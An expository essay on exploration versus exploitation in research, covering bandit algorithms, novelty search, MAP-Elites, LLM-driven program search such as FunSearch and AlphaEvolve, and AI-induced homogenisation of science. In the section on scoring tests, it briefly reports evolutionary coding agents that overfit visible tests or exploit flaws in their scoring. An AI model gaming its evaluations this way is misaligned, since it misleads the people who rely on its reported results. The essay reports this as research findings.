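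Greedy choice does work in some settings. If patients differ enough, a doctor who always picks the treatment that looks best for the patient in front of her ends up using both treatments. Variety among patients can then substitute for deliberate exploration, though Banihashem and colleagues point out that the proofs of this require strong assumptions.

With the better-known exploring rules, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from one million patients to ten million therefore increases the loss under these rules by about a sixth, while a greedy doctor's loss would grow tenfold.

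One such rule is *UCB1*, short for upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each option's success rate and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 ln N / J), where N is the number of trials so far and J is how many of them used that option. Suppose the old treatment has cured 450 of 900 patients and the new one 45 of 100. The old treatment scores 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62, and the new one scores 0.45 + 0.37 = 0.82, so the doctor uses the new treatment despite its worse record. If the new treatment keeps curing 45%, she returns to the old one after about 360 more patients. The bonus for whichever treatment she isn't using slowly rises, so she never drops either for good.

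In *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, the doctor randomly draws a possible success rate for each treatment from her current beliefs, then uses the treatment with the higher draw. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the new treatment is better, she still gives it to about 10% of her patients.

A researcher who makes several decisions in a row has a selfish reason to explore, because she can use what she learns. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) asked whether a group explores enough when each member makes a short burst of decisions. One example is people who each try a few ways of prompting an AI tool and share what worked. Each person in the model knows all earlier results and plans a fixed number of decisions as well as possible. For any fixed burst length, the group still fails with positive probability and its regret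 is still linear.

Suppose a new treatment has cured 40 of 100 patients and the old one is known to cure half. A doctor with only ten patients left has nothing to gain from trying the new one. Even if it cured the first nine, its record would be 49 out of 109, or 45%, and she would go back to the old treatment for the tenth. The next doctor faces the same record and reasons the same way. A series of researchers on short contracts might also stop exploring for this reason.

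Wu and O'Connor considered whether science could imitate the exploring rules. If scientists could coordinate perfectly, they could agree on which theory was best and still assign a few laboratories to test the others, so nobody would need to be stubborn or uninformed. But the rules assume one decision-maker who sees every result, whereas scientists choose their own projects. Laboratories cannot easily switch topics because they depend on their existing equipment and ideas. Information also spreads poorly among scientists, who often go on citing papers approvingly after journals have retracted them. A single AI system might avoid most of these problems, but it would still face another that Wu and O'Connor raise. Scientific evidence seldom arrives as a plain count of successes and failures, so researchers can reasonably disagree about which theory it favours.

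### Waiting until the credence falls to 0.01

If the doctor starts with a credence of 0.8 and drops the treatment once her credence falls to one half, the chance that she ever gives up a good treatment is at most 0.25. She can lower that risk by waiting longer. If she drops the treatment only when her credence falls to 0.01, her odds against it must first rise from 0.25 to 99. By the same argument as before, the chance that this ever happens to a good treatment is at most 0.25/99, or 1/396.

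If the treatment cures either 60% or 40% of patients and she updates after each one, the exact figures are as follows.

| Credence at which she drops the treatment | Failures must exceed cures by | Chance that she drops a good treatment | Average number of patients before she drops a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 20% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.23% | 75 |
| 0.001 | 21 | 0.02% | 105 |

Waiting for a credence of 0.01 therefore means giving a bad treatment to 55 more patients on average. The old treatment would have cured half of them and the bad one cures 40%, so the delay results in five or six fewer cures. By the doctor's credences, the smaller risk of losing a good treatment makes up for this within about a hundred patients. Reducing that risk tenfold again means giving the bad treatment to only another 30 patients.

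Patience requires many more trials when the options are nearly equal. In Zollman's 2007 model, the new method succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. A scientist who starts with 0.8 confidence that the new method is better, and drops it when her confidence falls to one half, needs about 170,000 trials on average to abandon a worse method. If she waits until her confidence falls to 0.01, she needs about 750,000. Each extra trial loses only a thousandth of a success on average, so waiting loses about 570 successes in total, but few real fields could run that many trials.

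This rule also weakens the case for withholding results. If six doctors all start with 0.8 confidence in a good treatment, share everything, and abandon it only when their confidence falls to 0.01, the chance that they ever abandon it is still at most 1/396. They also collect evidence six times as fast as one doctor would.

A hypothesis that starts out unpopular gets much less protection. At a starting credence of 0.05, the odds against the treatment are 19 to 1, so the bound is 19/99, or about 0.19. If the starting credence is below 0.01, the doctor never tries the treatment.

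### Optimal explorers who still give up

A perfectly rational explorer can also settle on the wrong option. Manso and Pourbabaee credit this result to the economist Michael Rothschild, who in 1974 studied a single agent choosing between two options. Economists call the outcome *incomplete learning*. It happens because the agent values a success now more than the same success later, and at some point the information from another trial is worth less to her than what she would give up to get it.

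In 1979 the statistician John Gittins published a solution for agents who discount future payoffs at a constant rate and whose options reveal nothing about one another. The agent gives each option a number, now called its *Gittins index*, and always uses the option with the highest index. The index is the fixed payment per round at which she would be equally happy to take the payment forever or to try the option now and keep the right to switch to the payment later. An uncertain option's index is higher than its expected payoff because it includes the value of what she might learn. If bad luck pushes a good option's index below that of a reliable one, she may never try the good option again.

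*Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) presents a model that can be used to calculate how often this happens. A new technology is either good or bad, and only a good one ever produces a success, so a single success proves that the technology is good. Suppose working on it costs 1 a month, a success is worth 2, and a good technology produces one success a month on average. An agent starts with a credence of 0.6 that the technology is good, and this credence falls as time passes without a success.

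A myopic agent stops when her credence falls to 0.5, after about 12 days, and abandons a good technology 67% of the time. An agent who discounts the future at 10% a month holds out until her credence is 0.083, nearly three months later, and abandons a good technology 6% of the time. At a discount rate of 1% a month, she does so 0.7% of the time. Patient agents rarely make this mistake, but any agent who discounts the future at all will sometimes make it.

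This is consistent with the results about logarithmic regret. Regret gives the millionth patient the same weight as the first, so a rule that minimises it can never stop checking, whereas an agent who discounts gives the millionth patient very little weight.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn then connect many such agents, who see their neighbours' successes but not their failures or effort. In a complete network, the whole group experiments only as much as one agent would alone. A hundred agents who discount at 10% a month would therefore still abandon a good technology 6% of the time, and would do so sooner than a single agent. When the agents form a line, news travels so slowly that they keep experimenting themselves, and together they eventually learn the truth.

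Total information falls as the network becomes denser, but the agents are best off at a moderate density, where enough of them experiment and successes still spread quickly. This resembles the Zollman effect but has a different cause: Zollman's scientists are misled by one another's unlucky results, while these agents stop experimenting early partly because they expect to hear of a colleague's success. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of shale gas companies in which rules requiring firms to disclose their chemicals increased learning between firms and reduced innovation.

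Copies of one AI system that all valued the group's success equally would have no reason to free-ride, so they could share every result and still explore for as long as exploring benefited the group. They would give up too early only if the system discounted the future too steeply or started with too low a credence.

### How structural biology laboratories allocate their trials

Some real laboratories do explore. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (2025), Zhuo studied the Protein Structure Initiative, a programme on which the US National Institutes of Health spent $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015. Its laboratories ran nearly a million trials to work out the shapes of more than 300,000 proteins, and 98% of the trials failed. Zhuo treated each protein as an arm and asked which rule best predicted how the laboratories would allocate their next trials.

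In every laboratory, a version of UCB1 whose bonus shrank over time fitted the managers' decisions best, ahead of greedy choice, the Gittins index and Thompson sampling. The managers may not have calculated this bonus, but they often gave trials to proteins with no clear immediate benefit, as the rule would.

Zhuo also simulated what other rules would have achieved. Greedy rules did worse in every laboratory. Exploring for a set period and then committing to the best options could have improved one large laboratory's results by up to 28%. In some other laboratories, none of the practical alternatives Zhuo tested beat what the managers were already doing.

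Zollman's assumption of myopia therefore seems wrong for these laboratories. They were unusual, though, because each had managers who could assign trials across thousands of projects and see all the results. The projects also did not compete to answer one question, since a laboratory that solved one protein still wanted to solve the others. The study is good evidence that an organisation can explore sensibly when it controls its own budget, but it provides little evidence about whether independent scientists will keep testing an unpopular theory.

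### Hypotheses that are not on the list

Zhuo did not model how the laboratories chose which proteins to consider. Nearly all of bandit theory also takes the options as given. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, for example, assume a fixed set of possible actions. An exploring rule can then guarantee that every option on the list is tested, but it cannot test one that nobody has thought of.

A missing hypothesis can also invalidate the guarantees for the options on the list. The doctor who waits for a credence of 0.01 assumes that the new treatment cures either 60% or 40% of patients. Suppose it actually cures 52%, still slightly better than the old treatment's 50%. There is then about a 30% chance that failures will at some point outnumber cures by 15, more than a hundred times the risk she thinks she is taking. If that happens, she will be 99% sure that the treatment cures only 40%. More patience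 would reduce the risk, but a better remedy is to consider more possible success rates, as the scientists in Zollman's 2010 model did.

This is harder in real research because the list of options has no end. UCB1 gives an untried option an infinite bonus, so the doctor tries everything at least once. If colleagues kept suggesting new treatments faster than she could test them, she would never try any treatment twice. Somebody has to decide which suggestions deserve a trial, and the theorems about regret don't help with that decision.

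The list can also be too coarse. A funder in the 1920s who reserved a tenth of ulcer research funding for the bacterial hypothesis would probably have spent much of the money on Edward Rosenow's work on streptococci. The hypothesis would have received its share of trials and failed most of them, because Rosenow was looking for the wrong bacteria in the wrong places.

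## Algorithms that keep many solutions alive, since 2008

An exploring rule such as UCB1 divides trials among options already listed, whereas evolutionary algorithms create new options as they go. They hold a population of candidate solutions, make altered copies of some, and usually keep the copies that score best. Left to itself, such a population tends to fill up with near-copies of one fairly good solution. Since 2008 computer scientists have built search programs that prevent this by rewarding unusual candidates or reserving places for them.

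### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, which grips harder when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards. They call such intermediate steps *stepping stones*.

Their program, *novelty search*, selects candidates only for being different, and checks the goal only to know when to stop. In the main experiment, it evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze:

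1. The program runs each robot for a fixed time and records its *behaviour*, which here means only the place where it stops.
2. It finds the k nearest places where other robots have stopped. The robot's novelty is the average distance to them, or ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
3. If the novelty is above a threshold, it stores the place in a permanent *archive*, so later robots earn little by stopping there again.
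4. It breeds the next robots from the most novel ones.

Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in the maze. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of about 122.

They compared this with an ordinary program that selected robots for stopping close to the goal, and with one that selected at random. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to go a long way through places that scored badly to reach the goal.

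| What the program selects for | Medium maze, runs solved out of 40 | Hard maze, runs solved out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 | 4 |

Even in the medium maze, the goal-driven program needed about three times as many trials as novelty search. In a second experiment, simulated two-legged robots produced by novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for those produced by a program that rewarded distance.

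Novelty search applies a rule like that of Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks to a whole population from one central program.

### Objections to novelty search

Lehman and Stanley argued that a search for novelty need not wander forever through endless new behaviours, because most tasks limit what can happen. In a maze, many different neural networks bring a robot to the same spot, and the walls restrict which spots it can reach. To test this, they removed two outer walls so that robots could leave the maze, and novelty search then solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. They accepted that novelty search needs a restricted space, but pointed out that the goal-driven program solved the same maze in only 2 of 100 runs. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it gives no reason to use novelty search in an open space.

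Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, also say that novelty search works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large, but one of Lehman and Stanley's results seems to contradict this. When they recorded each robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour, novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. The length of the description probably matters less than how easily a robot can do something new but useless. A robot inside the maze's walls has to learn to steer before it can reach a new place, while a robot outside them only has to drift off at a slightly different angle. Similarly, a program rewarded only for proposing scientific hypotheses unlike earlier ones could easily propose new but useless ones.

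Novelty search also does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggested refining its best discoveries with an ordinary program, or rewarding novelty and performance together. They cite experiments by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while the combination gave more exact solutions.

Another problem is that the designer's description of behaviour already contains knowledge about the task. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. That description treats robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far from it, so the program discarded robots that could have led to a solution.

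### MAP-Elites and a grid of batteries

Mouret and Clune's *MAP-Elites* keeps good solutions of many kinds. The user chooses a performance score and features that distinguish kinds of solution. For robots, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. The features divide the possible robots into a grid of cells, such as "tall and light", and the program looks for the fastest robot in each. Researchers call such programs *quality-diversity algorithms*.

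MAP-Elites starts by placing random solutions in their cells. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the solution there, and works out which cell the copy belongs in. The copy goes in if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the occupant, so a solution competes only with others that belong in the same cell.

The example of the three-part battery, in which a laboratory got stuck at a score of 0.6, shows why this helps. Suppose MAP-Elites sorts battery designs into four cells, by whether the electrode and the electrolyte are each old or new. One possible run goes as follows.

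| Battery | Score | Cell (electrode, electrolyte) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three old parts | 0.6 | Old, old | Kept, because the cell is empty |
| The same with a new separator | 0.4 | Old, old | Rejected, because the occupant scores 0.6 |
| Three old parts, then a new electrode | 0.4 | New, old | Kept, because the cell is empty |
| The previous battery with a new electrolyte | 0.5 | New, new | Kept, because the cell is empty |
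| The previous battery with a new separator | 0.9 | New, new | Replaces the battery that scores 0.5 |

The program reaches the best battery through two that were worse than the one it started with. If the designer had sorted the batteries by case colour instead, the program would have put an all-old battery in the red cell and another in the blue cell. Both would have beaten every battery with one new part, so the program would have stayed at 0.6 forever, even with a full grid.

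Mouret and Clune found in preliminary experiments that the best solution from MAP-Elites was often better than the one found by programs that searched only for the best. However, the solutions in different cells can be closely related. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that high-performing solutions tend to have similar underlying designs even when they behave very differently.

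MAP-Elites is good evidence against the claim that a community needs many independent minds to keep rival hypotheses alive. It runs under one controller, with no stubborn members and no restrictions on who sees which results. Its rule requires it to keep developing a kind of solution even when other kinds score higher.

The diversity in the grid is not transient, though, because the program never drops the weaker kinds. This does little harm when a bad battery exists only in a simulation. But if the program assigned patients to the old treatment or the new one, with a cell for each, it would keep giving the worse treatment to about half of them until somebody decided to stop.

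### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Older evolutionary programs altered solutions at random, and most of the changes were useless. Newer ones use a language model to suggest changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built to search for computer programs that solve mathematical problems. FunSearch gives the language model two earlier programs, the model writes a new one, and an automatic test scores the result.

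FunSearch divides its programs into separate populations, called *islands*. It prompts the model with programs from only one island at a time and adds the new program to that same island. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, it also groups programs by their pattern of scores on different test cases, so that many copies of one approach do not crowd out the rest.

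This is closer to transient diversity than MAP-Elites is, because rival approaches develop separately for a while before stronger ones replace the weaker ones. It also resembles Jonard and colleagues' nearly separate groups of scientists.

One problem FunSearch worked on was finding the largest possible *cap set*, a collection of points on a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, about 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success. Even with islands inside each run, much of the useful variety came from starting new runs.

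Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Its database of earlier programs combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands, but the paper gives few details. *OpenEvolve*, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, gives each island its own grid, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025).

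By 2026 researchers were using such systems widely. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to tighten the limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size, and *MadEvolve* (2026) applied a similar method to cosmology. The work closest to choosing between scientific hypotheses is *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026). Its system, EvoDiverse, looks for equations that explain data, and it found more accurate and more varied equations than two other methods based on language models.

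### Removing the diversity mechanism

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without its database by giving the language model the same starting program every time. Results were much worse on both problems they tried. But this change removed both the variety and everything the system had learned, so the test does not show how much the variety contributed.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a better test, in which a plain list of the highest-scoring solutions replaced the MAP-Elites grid. The paper concludes that the grid was "clearly necessary" to beat AlphaEvolve's results. Moving solutions between islands also helped, but moving too many reduced variety and made results worse.

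Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their program keeps only the best solution so far, with no archive or islands. In each round, it uses a language model to generate up to 512 altered versions and moves to the best of them if it is at least as good as the current one. The program set a new record among published methods for fitting 26 circles into a square, and it also beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Both margins over AlphaEvolve were below 0.01%. It finished 4% behind on a third problem, about sets of numbers. Beck and colleagues also tried adding several diversity mechanisms and found them unnecessary.

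Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 on each attempt. Asking a language model for many independent solutions and keeping the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of earlier working solutions did so on six. They could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences.

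These results may conflict because a language model can change a lot at once. A laboratory that can replace all three battery parts at once reaches 0.9 directly and does not need to keep inferior designs. Brackbill and Centola's participants, who could change only one variable at a time, gained from variety. The mathematical problems also have exact, fast tests, so a program can make thousands of attempts in a few hours. Where each attempt is a slow experiment, a searcher that keeps only its current best solution has far fewer chances to find a better one.

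### What the designer still decides

The designer of a quality-diversity program chooses which differences it uses to sort solutions into cells. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to rank documents, sorts programs by the length of their code and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. These measures can easily separate programs that share an idea, and they can also put programs with different ideas in the same cell. If a designer in 1960 had sorted ulcer treatments by price and by whether they involved surgery, antibiotics would have shared a cell with cheap drugs against acid, and only the treatment with the better score would have been kept.

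Some systems let a language model decide what counts as a different solution. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) has one propose the features used to compare solutions, and reports that it easily produces features that seem relevant but much less easily ones that lead to useful variety. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model decides whether each new hypothesis is different enough to keep. The archive kept growing, but the average difference in meaning between its entries hardly changed after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries differed from their neighbours but fell within the range the archive already covered. *DEI* (2026) proposes drawing suggestions from several language models, because FunSearch sends every request to the same one.

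A problem's formulation can matter more than the search method. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one of the nine problems to allow a larger class of solutions. With the old formulation, AlphaEvolve and every method they tested had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new one, all the methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

The designer also chooses the scoring test, and keeping a variety of solutions doesn't correct a bad test. Scoring ulcer treatments by how many ulcers healed within a month would have favoured acid-reducing drugs, while scoring them by how many ulcers came back within a year would have favoured antibiotics. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues studied 121 runs of four evolutionary systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They rescored some of the winning programs on hidden tests and found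 that two of the four systems had fitted the visible tests too closely on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's visible score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

Chance can mislead these programs too. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design ways of combining a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Each method scored its designs on only three noisy trials and so tended to pick lucky ones. All the methods did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. More trials per design would reduce this error, as they did for the doctor who waited for a hundred patients.

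*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second AI agent that rejects programs that exploit flaws in the scoring test. The agent can catch these programs, but it can't tell whether the test measures the wrong thing. Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to problems that a computer can score, which excludes research that depends on manual experiments. Marshall's bacteria, for example, would have failed any automatic test that discarded the cultures after two days.

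## Many scientists using the same AI tools, 2021–2026

Most scientists who use AI still decide for themselves what to do after asking a chatbot for ideas or using a prediction program that somebody else built. But if thousands of them consult the same few systems, their choices may become more alike. Computer scientists call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop.

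### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

The usual worry about monoculture is that a shared algorithm could fail everywhere at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also do harm under ordinary conditions. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithmic ranking available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

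The same logic can apply to research. Suppose two laboratories can each test one compound from a long list, and only one compound works. Each laboratory's own chemists rank the right compound first 60% of the time and near the bottom otherwise. A prediction program ranks it first 70% of the time, second 10% of the time and near the bottom otherwise. The two teams of chemists make their mistakes independently, but the program gives both laboratories the same ranking.

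| Who uses the program | Each laboratory's chance of testing the right compound | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 84% |
| One | 49% with the program, 39% without | 88% |
| Both | 40% | 80% |

Each laboratory improves its own chances by using the program, whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it, and both do worse than if it did not exist. When the program overlooks the right compound, neither laboratory has a second opinion. If they choose without consulting each other, both test the program's top-ranked compound, and the chance of success falls to 70%.

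Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however good the human judges are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

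But the harm is often small. In one of their examples, the people hired were worth about 4% less in total, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average payoff fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. A much better algorithm helps everyone. For example, a program that ranked the right compound first 90% of the time would help both laboratories. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit for the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave.

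### The illusion of exploratory breadth

In the example, the right compound is at least on the list. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are more concerned about hypotheses that AI tools cannot test. They describe an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but explore only those that suit their AI tools. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers relied more on questionnaires about behaviour and less on observing it, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

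Messeri and Crockett also point out that a tool's builders make dozens or even hundreds of decisions about its data and training. Other teams adopt the tool without seeing those decisions, and may assume it is the only sensible way to study the question. Doctors similarly overlooked Palmer's choice of stain.

They argue that better AI models alone will not remove these illusions, because the illusions also come from whom scientists trust and how they choose questions. They seem right about trust, but a tool that could run new kinds of experiment would at least widen the range of hypotheses it could test. Their paper is a warning based on earlier research into how people misjudge their own understanding, and it does not measure whether science has narrowed.

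### More papers on fewer topics

For *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers, but the study could not fully establish that AI caused it.

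To measure breadth, they turned each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields, seemingly mainly because scientists use AI where there is already plenty of data. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also reports that research using AI concentrates on fewer topics.

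Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. In Zollman's models, scientists who hear less from one another stay more varied. The scientists using AI communicated less but were still less varied, probably because they used the same methods and data.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Scientists could have added a narrow set of AI papers to everything they were already doing. Papers that use the same technique may also describe it in similar words, which could make their topics seem more alike than they are. Most of the AI in the study, such as programs that classify images, was older than chatbots.

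### A hundred teams with an AI adviser

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used a simulation to study when shared advice does harm. A hundred simulated research teams search an NK landscape for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no choices. An AI tool can advise on ten of these, such as how to predict a drug's chemical properties, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial.

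In each round, a team has a 10% chance of looking at its neighbours' strategies and copying the best one. Otherwise it either asks the AI tool or changes one choice within its own expertise, which covers ten of the 20 choices in the main simulations. It keeps only changes that improve its score, but a failed attempt still uses the round. The researchers compared three kinds of tool with no tool.

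| Kind of advice | What the tool recommends | When it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The ten AI-related choices of the most successful team | When the problem split cleanly and teams used the tool moderately |
| Randomised | The same ten choices from a random team in the top tenth | When the problem split cleanly |
| Personalised | The one AI-related change that would most improve the asking team's own strategy | On most problems |

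A problem splits cleanly when the value of each AI-related choice depends mainly on the other AI-related choices. Uniform advice helped when at least 80% of the links between choices were within the same half of the problem. At 70% or below, it made little difference or did harm, especially with heavy use.

Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity over the whole simulation by counting the choices on which each pair of teams differed. Uniform advice reduced it by 25% on average. On cleanly divided problems, the teams often became alike by adopting something better, so the reduction was not always bad.

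Uniform advice did harm in two ways, the first of which was premature convergence. Every team that asked received the current leader's choices, so the community improved quickly and then got stuck, as Lazer and Friedman's well-connected groups had. The harm was greater in more capable communities. Teams that could vary only five choices themselves kept a small benefit, but for teams that could vary 15, the early gains often turned into losses.

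The other harm was wasted time. The leader's AI-related choices worked well with the leader's other ten choices but often not with another team's, as when laboratory A's battery got worse after it copied only B's electrode. A team rejected advice that didn't fit, but it had already used up a round it could have spent exploring. Without the tool, a team explored in 90% of rounds. Asking for advice in half of those rounds cut exploration to 45% of all rounds, and the heaviest use tested cut it to about 11%. The community then had fewer new strategies to learn from.

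Randomised advice reduces the crowding but does not account for each team's circumstances, which is why it failed on tightly connected problems. Personalised advice addresses both harms, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. It worked even better when teams spent more of their own effort on the choices the tool could not advise on.

However, the personalised tool has an unrealistic advantage. It is given full information about the asking team's strategy and the exact results of changes nobody has tried, while the uniform tool is told only which team is currently doing best. Some of the personalised tool's success may therefore come from having those results in advance rather than from personalisation. Fazelpour and colleagues found that a version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse. Another version, which copied ten choices from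 whichever other team had the most suitable ones for the asking team, did much better than uniform advice. This suggests that fitting the advice to the team matters, but this version also needed the results of combinations nobody had tried.

The teams can also see the true score of any strategy, so bad advice never misleads them. Chance can mislead real researchers, as it did the ten doctors, so shared advice could do more harm in practice than in the simulation.

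### Giving researchers different ideas

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical remedy in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. Their system, DivAlign, suggests one research project to each of 95 AI researchers. It builds a profile of each researcher from their publications, has a language model propose five projects, and scores each project for how well it suits the researcher. It then lowers each score by 0.2 times the project's similarity to the closest one it has already given someone else.

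Suppose a project has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to a colleague's. Its final score is 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66. A second project with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.77 − 0.08 = 0.69, so the researcher gets the second project.

When the model saw only a short biography and a list of publications, the average similarity between a researcher's project and the closest one given to anyone else was 0.704. A detailed profile alone did not reduce it (0.706). Generating five projects and choosing the best fit reduced it to 0.663, and the penalty reduced it to 0.608, with almost no loss of fit. Personalised advice can still lead researchers to similar projects unless something keeps track of what everyone else has been told. A stronger language model made the best-fitting projects more alike (0.689), so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

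A language model judged the fit, and nobody carried out the projects, so the study cannot show whether the extra variety would lead to more discoveries.

### Evidence that AI broadens research

Other studies have found scientists exploring more widely. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early drug development has not yet shifted in the same way. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, so the rise in basic research is consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI research goes where data are available.

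Chatbots may also help people find less familiar work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who began using language models to write later cited more books and slightly newer, less-cited papers. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, people who reached a large preprint archive through Bing opened a wider range of documents than those who came through Google.

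Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. They also spread out more evenly across fields, and papers became less concentrated in popular topics. AI may not have caused these changes, because the scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI were already more adventurous before chatbots.

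Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little change in either direction. They compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been falling since long before chatbots appeared. Most of the apparent sharp drop in the health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions.

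These findings may be consistent if the effect depends on how capable the AI is. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Gans found in two other models that moderately capable AI encourages researchers to fill in well-understood areas, and that only highly capable AI leads them to more novel work.

All these studies count topics, fields or references rather than rival answers to the same question. Doctors in the 1950s could have studied hundreds of topics related to ulcers while all assuming that acid was the cause. A better test would follow a few open questions and count how many papers still pursue each hypothesis, as Radomski and colleagues did for ulcers.

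### Shared methods, separate decisions

Shared AI tools mainly concentrate priors and methods. Researchers who ask the same model for ideas get similar suggestions about what looks promising, because those suggestions draw on the same training data. Switching to another company's model may not help much. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that ideas from different language models were still more alike than human papers on the same subjects. A tool that shows everyone what the most successful team is doing, like the uniform adviser in the simulation, also concentrates information.

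For now, many people still decide how to allocate research effort and judge its results. A researcher can ignore a chatbot's suggestion, as Warren ignored colleagues who told him the stomach was sterile, and can still try to persuade a journal to publish the work. Messeri and Crockett describe proposals that could change this by having AI systems review papers and predict which findings other researchers could reproduce. If a whole field relied on a system like DivAlign, that system would also do part of the job of Kitcher's central planner.

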